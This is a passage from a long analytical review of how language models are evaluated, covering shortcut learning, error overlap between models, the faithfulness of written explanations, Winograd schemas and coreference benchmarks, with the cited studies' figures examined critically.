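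The apparent error changes what a reader would conclude from the summary. Gpt-oss-120b and DS70B both score 74.6 on UKP, but the summary makes gpt-oss-120b appear to lead by almost 19 points. Voting over the four prompts raises Llama 3.3 70B's F1 to 74.7, a gain of about 3 points if measured from 71.6, but the summary's figure of 53.7 makes the gain look like 21 points.

The F1 scores in the appendix seem to have the opposite flaw, since they leave out unreadable answers and so don't reflect how many there were. When the smallest Llama model reasoned step by step on the iDebate portal, 545 of its 2,000 answers, more than a quarter, were unreadable. Its accuracy was 40.7%, or about 814 correct answers out of 2,000. Its F1 was 55.9%, which matches those 814 answers as a share of the 1,455 readable ones.

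### Finding slices that nobody labelled

A researcher has to know that a slice exists before measuring it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examines test sets in which nobody has marked the important subgroups. In medical images, a class such as "abnormal" can include both common, harmless findings and a rare, dangerous one. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, which the overall scores had obscured.

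The medical study tested three ways to find such subsets. Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label them, they can read the model's errors and look for patterns, or an algorithm can group similar cases. Pietroń and colleagues read the errors, which can suggest a subset the model handles badly but can't measure its accuracy there. The medical study found hidden failures in subsets that were rare, had subtle distinguishing features, or were poorly labeled. Low accuracy on a subset of an argument dataset could likewise come from the model misreading the sentences or from annotators mislabeling them.

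When no subclass labels exist, clustering can give a rough estimate of how well a model does on its worst subclass. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that estimates the missing subclasses by clustering and then trains the model to do better on the worst of them. On average, performance on the worst cluster differed from performance on the worst true subclass by less than half as much as overall performance did. If a model scored 90% overall and 60% on its worst subclass, an error of that size would put the estimate within 15 points of the truth, which is close enough for a warning but not for a precise measurement.

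The results of such searches also vary with the algorithm's random starting point. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) therefore averages over several starts, and compares the discovered groups with groups based on recorded information such as a patient's age or sex. In argument datasets, researchers can use the topic, sentence length and the presence of words such as "but" or "this" in the same way, without extra labelling. Irony and implied criticism have no such marker, so researchers would need people to label them or an algorithm to find them.

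Anyone who searches through many slices will find a bad one by chance. If a model is right on 92% of all sentences and someone draws 20 random groups of 100 sentences, the model will typically be right on about 87% of the worst group. A slice found by searching therefore needs a second test on new sentences.

### Do models miss the same sentences?

Comparing two models' errors can reveal a hidden slice of items before anyone knows what those items have in common. Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, measures the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. It is 1 if the two models fail on exactly the same items and 0 if they share no errors. Among 17 systems, the overlap varied substantially between pairs of models and between tasks, which accuracy alone would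 not show.

Suppose two models each label 1,000 sentences, of which 100 contain "but". Each model misreads 80% of the sentences with "but" and 10% of the rest, so it makes 170 errors and has an accuracy of 83%. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, the models share 64 errors on the sentences with "but" and 9 on the others. They therefore share 73 of the 267 sentences that at least one of them misreads, an overlap of 0.27. If each model's 170 errors were instead scattered at random over all 1,000 sentences, the accuracy would be the same but the overlap would be about 0.09.

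The overlap between two models' errors has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how many errors the models make. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports this chance value for three text-classification tasks. In one, it is 0.13, which is the overlap two models would have if each mislabeled about 23% of the documents and their errors were unrelated. In another, the two highest overlaps were between runs of the same model with different prompts.

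Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models from the same company or with the same architecture.

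Pietroń and colleagues describe their failure modes as shared across models, but they do not report how many sentences the models missed in common. Agreement between their three models would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share errors regardless of the sentences. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that model families differ in the kinds of errors they make, so a weakness with contrast in these models may not extend to others.

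A high overlap between models' errors may come from hard sentences or from bad labels. If the annotators mislabelled a sentence, two models that read it correctly will give the same answer and both be marked wrong. Relabelling the sentences that several models missed would help separate the two cases, as long as people, not models, do it. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge tends to accept the errors it shares with the model it is judging.

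## Can a model give the right label for the wrong reason?

Suppose that in the debate on banning cars, nearly every sentence that mentions asthma supports the ban. A model could label these sentences "for" from that word alone and almost always be right, without working out what they say about asthma. Researchers call such a surface cue a shortcut. Someone who reads only the model's errors won't notice it, because the shortcut produces right answers until the model is given a sentence such as "Asthma is no reason to ban cars."

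### An argument test that BERT nearly passed

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, released in 2018, gives a model a claim and a reason and asks which of two warrants, or unstated assumptions, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The alternative is that they all do, which would make the same reason support the opposite claim. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and only one system scored above 60% in a competition that year.

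Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then trained BERT on the task's 1,210 training items. Its best run reached 77%, three points below the 79.8% average of people without training in the task. Trained people averaged 90.9%. BERT's median over 20 runs was lower, at 71.2%, but even that was surprising because the items require knowledge about search engines, monopolies and much else that the training set doesn't supply.

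Niven and Kao noticed that in the items that were easy for BERT, cue words in the warrants, above all "not", indicated the correct answer. In 64% of all items, "not" appears in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant is correct 61% of the time. This cue is weak by itself. Following it and guessing on the remaining items would give about 57% accuracy, and only 52% on the test items, where "not" is less reliable. BERT must have combined it with other cues, and Niven and Kao found several, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot".

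Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone to test how far such cues could take a model. The best run scored 71%, even though there is no argument to complete without a claim or a reason. Adding only the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding only the claim raised it by two. These figures add up to BERT's best score on the full task, 77%, so Niven and Kao concluded that cues account for all of it. The sum is less convincing than it looks because it uses only the best runs. The median fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added.

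Their adversarial test set is much stronger evidence. For each item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which made the other warrant the correct one. In one copy, for example, the claim became "Google is a harmful monopoly". A model that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times and is right once. If it gets 77% of the original items right, it gets 23% of the copies right and averages 50%. BERT's median accuracy on the combined set was 50.5%, and its best run reached 53%.

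Niven and Kao write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is a fair reading of the models they trained, but those models learned from the original items, where the warrants alone were often enough to identify the right answer. They could often succeed without learning how the claim mattered. When Niven and Kao also trained BERT on negated items, it scored above chance, which they attribute to further cues that link claims to warrants. The experiment shows what BERT learned from this dataset, but is weaker evidence of what it could have learned from a better one.

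### Newer models on the same task

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes the original task among 46 tests of argumentation skills. Llama 3.3 70B had a macro F1 of 86.5% with instructions alone and 90.8% with four examples, about the level of trained people. It had no special training on the task, so it can't have learned the cues the way BERT did. But the items have been public for years, so they may have been in its general training data.

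These scores still don't show that the model follows the argument. A model that knows a lot about the world can take another shortcut and pick the true warrant. This gives the right answer in the original item, because other search engines don't redirect to Google. In the negated copy the right answer is the false warrant, and a model has to choose it because it fits the argument. ArgBench contains only the original version. Its task overview also lists the input as a claim and two warrants, with no reason. If the prompts left the reason out, the models did this well with part of the argument missing.

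Asking the models to write out their reasoning lowered their scores on this task. Llama 3.3 70B fell to 54.9%, and Qwen3-32B fell from 85.0% to 67.3%. Qwen's drop was partly technical, because it reached the length limit before answering 78% of the items that tested reasoning about arguments, and Ajjour and colleagues assigned random labels to those items.

### The same problem in textual inference

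In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. "The mayor criticised the shopkeepers" does not imply "The shopkeepers criticised the mayor", even though the two share all their words. In ordinary training data, a premise that overlaps this much with its hypothesis usually does imply it. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to catch models that rely on this overlap. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes how they generated its sentences from templates designed to make word overlap and similar rules of thumb fail.

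*UNMASK* (2026) repeated the experiment with BERT, which scored 84.6% on MNLI, a standard inference test, and 52.4% on HANS. In half of the HANS pairs, the premise implies the hypothesis, so always answering "yes" would score 50%. When the hypothesis shared its words with the premise but did not follow from it, BERT was right 9.5% of the time.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight current language models by deleting all the nouns from the test items and measuring how much of each model's lead over random guessing remained. On MNLI, the models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of their lead. On ANLI, a test whose writers tried to fool models, they kept 14% to 29%. Without nouns, Qwen3.8-27B had an accuracy of about 68% on MNLI and about 45% on ANLI, where guessing gives 33%. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about the same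 share of its lead on both tests.

The models may have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items from text written after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's instructions to writers, and others avoided its known cues, such as a "not" in hypotheses that contradict the premise. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their lead on the MNLI-style items. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", the seven models they tested kept more of their lead on the items without the cues. Memorisation can't explain this pattern, because no model had seen any of the items.

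But with the text intact, the same models got 93% to 98% of the items without cues right, so they could evidently draw the inference when no shortcut was available. The new items were fairly easy, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only those that volunteers had labelled as intended, and only one volunteer had labelled most of them. Even so, for current models this experiment supports only the claim that they can solve a test by a shortcut. BERT's results on negated claims and on HANS also support the claim that BERT could not solve those tests any other way.

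Some current models still fail the way BERT failed on HANS. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably". Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, scored 54.8% overall by answering "yes" nearly every time. On one kind of question where "no" was correct, it was right 3% of the time. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on the study's stricter measure, which penalises this bias.

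### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, so their reasons can be checked more directly. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, collected about 65,000 written explanations from six models answering multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and politics, in six languages. They translated the explanations into English, removed the final answer and asked another language model which answer the remaining text supported. If it chose a different answer from the original model's, or none, they counted a mismatch.

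In English, between 0.9% and 3.1% of the explanations did not match the answer, compared with 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean. The mismatches behind right answers matter most here, and they were rarer. Among right answers, 0.6% to 2.7% had a mismatched explanation in every language except Korean, where 6.3% to 8.9% did. If we counted only right answers with a matching explanation, the English accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B would fall from 88.6% to 87.0%.

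Differences this small depend heavily on the judging model. Ovalle and colleagues compared it with people on 24 explanations, and the model and the people chose the same answer for 15. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation rejects option A because Africa does not have the lowest economic growth, and settles on D, that growth has been steady. The judging model labeled it as supporting A, which seems to be a mistake. The translations add uncertainty too. A Spanish speaker checked 30 of them and found errors in two, and a mistranslated Korean explanation could easily look like one that doesn't support its answer.

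Other studies report far higher rates of faulty reasoning behind right answers, largely because they define a fault differently. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) checked 237 worked solutions to hard physics problems by three frontier models for any false statement, whether or not it affected the result. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained at least one. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) automatically scored the quality of explanations by models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and counted every explanation that scored below 0.8 as faulty.

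| Study | What counts as a fault | Share of right answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues, without Korean | The text supports another answer or none | 0.6–2.7% |
| Ovalle and colleagues, Korean | The same | 6.3–8.9% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false statement in the working | 15.6% |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | An automatic score below 0.8 | 50–69% |

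The models and tasks differ too, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the definitions. *GRACE* (2026) reports that 49.5% of explanations with an unfaithful step still end in the right answer. This is not the share of right answers that have unfaithful explanations. The corresponding figure for the physics problems is 24 out of 107, or 22%.

### What happens when someone objects

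Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, uses a different method, SIEV, to test whether a model keeps its answer after an objection. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. A second copy of the model then argues for a different answer, and the first copy answers again. Abbasloo tested 21 models this way on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

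On GSM8K, OpenAI's o3 fell only from 97.1% to 93.6%, while GPT-5-chat fell from 96.4% to 56.2%. GPT-5-chat therefore lost at least four in ten of its right answers. Judged by their first scores alone, the two models would have seemed about equally good.

Abbasloo interprets the drop as a sign of fragile reasoning, but the prompts may also explain it. The critic's instructions are to challenge the answer "no matter what", even if it believes the answer is correct. The first copy's prompt then attributes the objection to another agent and includes an instruction to "update your answer" in view of the arguments. A model that changes a right answer may have reasoned poorly the first time, or it may be doing what the prompt seems to call for. The average change was also negative for every model, as one would expect on a test where nearly all the first answers were right. GPT-5-chat could have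 gained at most 3.6 points but lost as many as 96.4.

The score also depends on the critic. GPT-5-nano disagreed with itself on only 15.5% of the maths problems, so its final score of 84.4% reflects a much easier test than o3's, whose critic disagreed on 95.5%. Abbasloo adjusts for this with a second score:

DS = final accuracy × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of items with a different answer from the critic)

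This gives o3 92.3% and GPT-5-nano 63.0%. But the adjustment counts only how often the critic disagrees, so a weak objection counts as much as a clever one. GPT-5's final accuracy rose by 5 to 14 points on the same questions when other models wrote the objections. SIEV does reveal a real difference in how well o3 and GPT-5-chat withstand bad objections, since they faced objections about equally often. But that difference gives little information about how they reached their first answers.

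### Which words a model reacts to

Researchers can also skip the explanation and look at the probabilities a model assigns to words. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, used pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". One prompt presents the first sentence as grammatical and the second as ungrammatical, and another prompt swaps the labels. The researchers measured how unexpected each word was by its perplexity, which is one divided by the probability the model gave to that word. The model counts as right if the correct prompt has lower perplexity. They then measured how much of the difference in perplexity came from the pivotal words, here "herself" and "himself".

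Prins and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks. On two grammar tasks and a task about stereotypes, the pivotal words explained at most half of the difference. On a task about ambiguous sentences, these words sometimes explained all of it. Models could also have high accuracy on a task without reacting mainly to the pivotal words. The researchers conclude that the models partly rely on cues other than the expected ones.

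However, the limit of one half may come from the formula. The measure behind these figures averages the shares of the pivotal words and subtracts the share of a typical word, which is usually small. The grammar and stereotype pairs each have two pivotal words. If "herself" accounts for 60% of the difference and "himself" for the other 40%, the two words explain all of it, but their average is 50%. The measure also reached only about 0.6 in a control task with nonsense words, where a single real word should have explained nearly everything.

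The method also assumes that a model reading correctly would react only at the pivotal word. But a reader who sees "himself" where "herself" belongs may then expect something different from the rest of the text, so changes at later words can result from having understood the pivotal one. In a sentence like "The ban would be a nuisance, but the air would be cleaner", it isn't clear which word should count as pivotal, since the meaning depends on how "but" relates the two clauses.

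### Explanations written to fit an answer

A more basic objection to methods that score written reasoning is that the text need not describe how the model got its answer. For example, in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), models had to write out the reasoning of a student who had reached a particular wrong answer. One model correctly derived 18, then changed the calculation for no good reason to arrive at 36. Another correctly found 10, then made a subtraction to get 4.

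These examples show that a model can produce reasoning to fit a conclusion, but the models were instructed to reach a set answer, so the examples don't show how often this happens without such instructions. Similarly, a model that labelled an argument "for" because of the word "asthma" could then write a sensible paragraph about air quality and health. A model could also read the sentence correctly and explain it badly. Changing the text and seeing whether the label changes, as Niven and Kao did, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the explanation.

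### People are inconsistent too

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested whether changing an irrelevant word changes people's answers, which in a model can look like a sign that it isn't really reasoning. In the study, 142 people and 46 language models chose between two possible endings to short everyday scenarios. People chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

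People's answers also depended on details that should not matter. In one scenario, coffee is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", and 79% of people chose it. When the question was about stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. Many models showed similar patterns. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again when they saw it later, so carelessness doesn't explain the human errors.

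The results on the stew question may reflect the choice of reference label as much as how people reason. A speaker who mentions a stove right after a stew usually means that the stew is being heated, and nearly everyone understood it that way. If annotators had chosen the label by majority, it would have been "warmer". Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their scenarios are somewhat ambiguous. But their main finding, that people too rely on the particular things a text mentions as well as on its logical form, still stands, because ambiguity alone doesn't explain why the coffee and stew results differ so much.

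BERT gave the same answer whether the claim was that Google is a harmful monopoly or that it isn't. People's sensitivity to coffee and stew doesn't show that they would do the same, so the comparison with people doesn't excuse a model that ignores half of its input. But if an irrelevant word changes a model's answer, we can't conclude from that alone that the model did no reasoning, unless we are willing to say the same of people.

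### When a right answer counts against a model

It makes sense, then, to reserve the word "failure" for wrong answers on items whose correct label careful readers agree on. By this standard, BERT's wrong answers on the adversarial set show that it failed at argument comprehension. Its right answers on the original set were poor evidence of the ability the task was meant to test, but they were not failures. When a model gives a right label with a weak explanation, the flaw is in the explanation, and it is a reason to test the model further.

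Niven and Kao's method would be easy to apply to argument classification. If the thesis becomes "The city should not ban cars from its centre", the labels "for" and "against" swap, while "no argument" stays the same. A model that relies on words tied to the topic would give the same labels as before, so it would misclassify each argument under one of the two theses. But a model that takes account of the thesis and still misreads "but" could pass this check on all the sentences without that word.

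## How well do models work out what a word refers to?

Pietroń and colleagues counted 433 reference errors, but they gave their models single sentences, and in some of these a word like "that" referred to nothing earlier in the text. A fair test of referential resolution must include the expressions a pronoun could stand for. The Winograd schema is the best-known test of this kind.

### The trophy and the suitcase

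In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", readers take "it" to mean the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", they take "it" to mean the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test for AI in 2010. He named them after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair about city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit. A program gets one sentence from each pair and chooses which of the two nouns the pronoun refers to.

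The twin sentence blocks shortcuts the same way as the negated claims Niven and Kao added to their test. A program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word fails in one of the two sentences.

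Clues that involve the changed word can still reveal the answer. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so Levesque's rules excluded a pair about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast (or so slow). But how often two words occur together depends on the texts counted, and Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped create the test, write that this rule was hard to check. Good pairs were also slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the version that many researchers use has only 273 sentences.

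At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance on Winograd schemas. By November 2019, a language model trained on similar sentences got 90.1% of a set of 273 schemas right. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that a program can solve the schemas without the general common sense the test was supposed to detect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in an email to Davis in 2011.

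### Scoring both twins together

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a model a point only if it got both twins right. They tested RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, after training it on about 41,000 crowd-written sentences from WinoGrande. They also tested it on two stripped versions of the sentences. One version deleted both nouns ("doesn't fit into because it is too large"), and the other kept only the part with the pronoun ("because it is too large"). RoBERTa still had to choose whether "it" meant the trophy or the suitcase.

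| Test set | What RoBERTa saw | Single sentences right | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schemas | Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Original schemas | Nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Original schemas | Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande | Full sentence | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande | Nouns deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande | Only the part with the pronoun | 53.1% | 22.3% |
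| Either | Guessing | 50% | 25% |

RoBERTa still got both sentences right in about four in five of the original pairs. The percentages fit 28 errors in 136 pairs, with at most one error per pair. So whenever RoBERTa failed on a pair, it had chosen the same noun in both sentences, a pattern that can be seen only by testing sentences in pairs.

Elazar and colleagues expect that people could not solve the stripped sentences, so they take a score above 50% as a sign that the model uses cues unrelated to the intended reasoning. The score of 64.9% on the original schemas is about five standard errors above guessing, while the 53.1% on WinoGrande is only about two above. But some of these cues may be real knowledge. For example, someone told only that "they advocated violence" and asked to choose between councilmen and demonstrators would probably pick the demonstrators, which is the right answer.

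Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, without training them on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun, hid the changed word and checked whether the model rated "large" or "small" as more likely. When they scored the twins together, every model performed at chance. Porada reports that Llama 3.1 70B, a much newer model from 2024, got 82% of the original sentences right with 32 worked examples in its prompt. Llama may have memorized some of these sentences, because one estimate that Porada cites puts up to 30% of them in the training text of Llama and other models.

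### Pronouns from real text

Levesque meant his schemas to be hard, so one might expect a system that does well on them to do well on ordinary pronouns too. Porada tested this on eleven datasets, five of Winograd-like items and six of pronouns from real text. Each item had a pronoun and two candidates for what it refers to. In one passage, U.S. citizens vote for members of Congress and other officials "to act on their behalf", and the system has to decide whether "their" refers to the citizens or to Congress.

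Porada compared Llama 3.1 70B with Maverick, a specialised coreference system trained on OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated news, conversations and web pages. A third system combined the two.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd schemas | 82% | 71% | 84% |
| OntoGUM (real text) | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| PreCo (real text) | 88% | 94% | 95% |

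Llama did better on four of the five Winograd-like datasets, while Maverick did better on pronouns from real text and on the fifth Winograd-like dataset, KnowRef, which consists of altered posts from internet forums. Prompted language models usually beat a rule-based system from 2013 on both kinds of data and lost only to systems trained on thousands of annotated documents, so the result does not mean that older methods are better in general.

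Part of Maverick's lead may come from knowing the annotators' conventions, since OntoGUM follows the OntoNotes guidelines. But PreCo departs from those guidelines in several ways, and Maverick led there by the same six points. Porada also checked whether Llama was overlooking simple facts such as gender and number. Adding such facts to the prompt changed its accuracy on that dataset from 86% to between 84% and 87%.

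The combined system used Maverick's answer when Maverick had linked more than two expressions in the document to the same person or thing, and Llama's answer otherwise. It matched or beat both systems on all three datasets, so Llama was apparently better with people and things that a text mentions rarely, and Maverick with those it mentions more often. Porada suggests another reason why schemas suit language models, but did not test it. A model can solve a schema by putting each noun in the pronoun's place and comparing how probable the resulting sentences are, which is close to what it was trained to do.

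Hartmann (2026) reports in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* that specialised systems also clearly beat those based on large language models in a 2025 competition on coreference in several languages. Language models that do well on Winograd schemas can therefore still be worse than the best available system at working out what pronouns refer to in an ordinary document.

### Annotators define coreference differently

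Some apparent failures to work out what a word refers to come from differences in how datasets define coreference. PreCo annotators link "he" and "the teacher" in "he is the teacher", but OntoNotes annotators don't. A PreCo text about melting permafrost mentions "trees" twice in general statements, and the annotators link the two mentions, which annotators following OntoNotes rules usually wouldn't do.

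Porada trained the same specialised system, LingMess, separately on PreCo and OntoNotes and tested both versions on PreCo. The score was a form of F1 that measures how closely a system's groups of linked expressions match the annotators' groups. The version trained on PreCo scored 76.3%, and the one trained on OntoNotes scored 64.2%. The gap was much wider for general nouns such as "trees" (70.5% and 12.0%) and for sentences like "he is the teacher" (63.7% and 0.8%). The version trained on OntoNotes was mostly applying the rules it had learned from that dataset. Porada singled out the kinds of expression that the two datasets treat differently, and these make up 34% of the linked expressions in PreCo. A single F1 score can therefore mix failures to resolve references with differences in definition.

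The ranking of systems can also change. A system called LinkAppend beat the OntoNotes version of LingMess on four of five other datasets, but on LitBank, a collection of English literature, it scored 64.3% to LingMess's 65.5%. LitBank's annotators marked only pronouns and a few categories such as people and places. Porada suggests that this favours LingMess, which links fewer expressions. But the difference is small and LitBank's test set has only ten documents, so it could be due to chance.

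### Pronouns with no clear answer

A Winograd schema always has one right answer, but pronouns in real text can be ambiguous. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", either woman could be the one moving. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", most readers would choose Matthew. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 968 ambiguous sentences and 962 clear ones. It measured how often the models named the right person in the clear sentences and how often they recognised the ambiguity in the others.

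| Who answered, and how | Clear sentences: right person | Ambiguous sentences: ambiguity recognised |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, "ambiguous" allowed, step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, "ambiguous" allowed | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| o3, "ambiguous" allowed | 41.6% | 73.2% |

When asked a plain question, the models rarely pointed out an ambiguity. When the prompt allowed "ambiguous" as an answer, GPT-4o recognised most of the ambiguous sentences, but its accuracy on the clear ones fell by more than half. A model that answered "ambiguous" to a random 83% of all sentences, and otherwise kept GPT-4o's usual accuracy, would get only about 15% of the clear sentences right. GPT-4o did better than that, so it wasn't just giving that answer at random.

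The table makes the comparison with people look fairer than it is. People chose from five answers, ranging from "definitely" one person through "mostly ambiguous" to "definitely" the other. Shore and colleagues counted "probably Matthew" as correct if the sentence was clear and as recognising the ambiguity if it wasn't, so a cautious person could be marked right on both kinds of sentence with the same answer. The prompts in the table gave the models no such middle option. If only "definitely" counts on the clear sentences, people score 50.9%, much closer to GPT-4o's 41.9%. When GPT-4o had the same five options as people, it scored 79.5% on the clear sentences with "probably" answers counted as correct, slightly more than people did.

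The five-option test itself gives better evidence of a real weakness. When a sentence was ambiguous, people moved strongly towards "mostly ambiguous", whereas GPT-4o moved only a little and Llama did not adjust. However, Shore and colleagues acknowledge that their clear sentences only favour one reading, and that more context could reverse it. "Ambiguous" is therefore sometimes a defensible answer even when it counts as an error under the reference labels.

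### Keeping track of a whole document

In longer texts, a pronoun may refer to something many sentences back. In *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave five small models stories in which a phrase refers to something about 6 or 15 sentences earlier. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B correctly answered nearly every question about what the phrase meant, at either distance. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on another set of stories, in which a mechanic kicks a metal chair, walks past a wooden desk and later feels foolish for having kicked "the metal furniture". The second piece of furniture may have caused the drop, but the two sets of stories also differ in other ways.

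*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) is a broader test with 11 tasks in 12 languages, though most tasks exist in only some of the languages. The tasks cover four areas: which people and things matter most in a text, which expressions refer to the same person or thing, how statements relate to each other, and bridging. In bridging, a new expression depends on an earlier one but refers to something else, as "the door" does after "I saw a house".

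In one task, models must classify whether two marked expressions refer to the same thing. Bu and colleagues made the "no" items difficult by using the wrong links to which a specialised coreference system gave the highest probability. With a few worked examples, GPT-5 scored 73.2% across all languages and 75.4% in English. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, scored 73.0% and 81.6%.

Without the examples, GPT-5 scored only 60.7% across all languages on the same texts, so some of its errors probably came from not knowing the annotators' rules. Some of those rules are debatable. In one item, a speaker has seen "mass strikes all around the world" in countries where "we wouldn't expect it". In the reference answer, "it" refers to the strikes, but "it" could also refer to the fact that people there are striking.

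Scores were far lower on a task where models count how many times a text mentions a certain person or thing. In English, no model gave the exact number more than 12% of the time. But this is weak evidence about how well models work out reference, because the right number can be as high as 20, and a model that resolves every pronoun but miscounts by one gets no credit. The prompt also omits the fact that pronouns count as mentions.

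In a bridging task, the model has to find the earlier expression that a new one depends on. For example, "the following month" makes sense only because the text has just mentioned February 1860. GPT-4o mini found the right expression 42% of the time and GPT-5 39%, roughly half as often as people did.

People did better than every model on all the English tasks. Only two people took part, with 30 items per task, so the size of the gap on any one task is uncertain, but a lead on all of them is unlikely to be chance. The prompts were also short, and Bu and colleagues think better ones could have raised the models' scores.

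### Small edits to dialogues

In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) changed details in dialogues and asked models yes-or-no questions about them. In one dialogue, someone asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the answer "he didn't" becomes "he did". Other edits swap names or places, change a number, or replace "and" with "or". A model passes only if it answers correctly for the original dialogue and all its edited versions (about four on average).

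Llama 3.3 70B was right on 82.7% of the original dialogues and 80.4% of the edited ones, but it got every answer right in only 61.2% of the groups. The edits made the questions only slightly harder, so most of the drop comes from the stricter scoring of groups.

Vashistha and colleagues also checked whether pronouns and similar references explained the errors of one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. On part of the test, it was right in 47 of the 71 cases that required resolving a reference (66%) and in 72 of the 129 that didn't (56%). The model therefore did no worse on cases with references, and its higher accuracy there could easily be due to chance. Someone who read only the errors might have blamed references, because 24 of the errors involved one.

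The same model had a much clearer weakness on questions about whether a character was sure of something, such as where the apples were. It answered "no" to all 90 of these questions, but the correct answer was "yes" for 57 of them. Those mistakes were among the roughly 145 it made on all the hand-edited dialogues and their originals.

### A test of "they" in 2026

Hartmann tested much newer models on 174 Reddit comments that contain "they" or a related form such as "their". The word can refer to a group, to one specific person, or to no one in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". More than 40 language model setups and 73 people chose among these three meanings.

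The best model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. The majority vote of the people was right on 86.2% of the comments, and the better half of them averaged 78.5%. One person scored 95.7%, but each person labelled only 48 comments, so that lead of about one point means little. Hartmann and a second linguist had agreed on the labels with a kappa of 0.83, which means they agreed on about 89% of the comments if the three meanings were equally common. Kimi K3 therefore matched the reference labels at least as well as another expert would be expected to, and the test leaves little room to measure further progress.

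The best current models therefore have no measurable gap to close on this task. But the task is easier than finding the exact person or thing that a pronoun stands for, because a model can tell that "they" means a group without knowing which group. Hartmann also left out comments whose meaning was completely unclear, so the results don't show whether the models would notice such ambiguity. In the test by Shore and colleagues, GPT-4o usually failed to notice it when given only a plain question.

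Porada measured the six-point gap on a 2024 model choosing between two candidates in real text. Newer models may have closed the gap, and running them on the same eleven datasets would test this.

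## How well do models follow contrast and other links between clauses?

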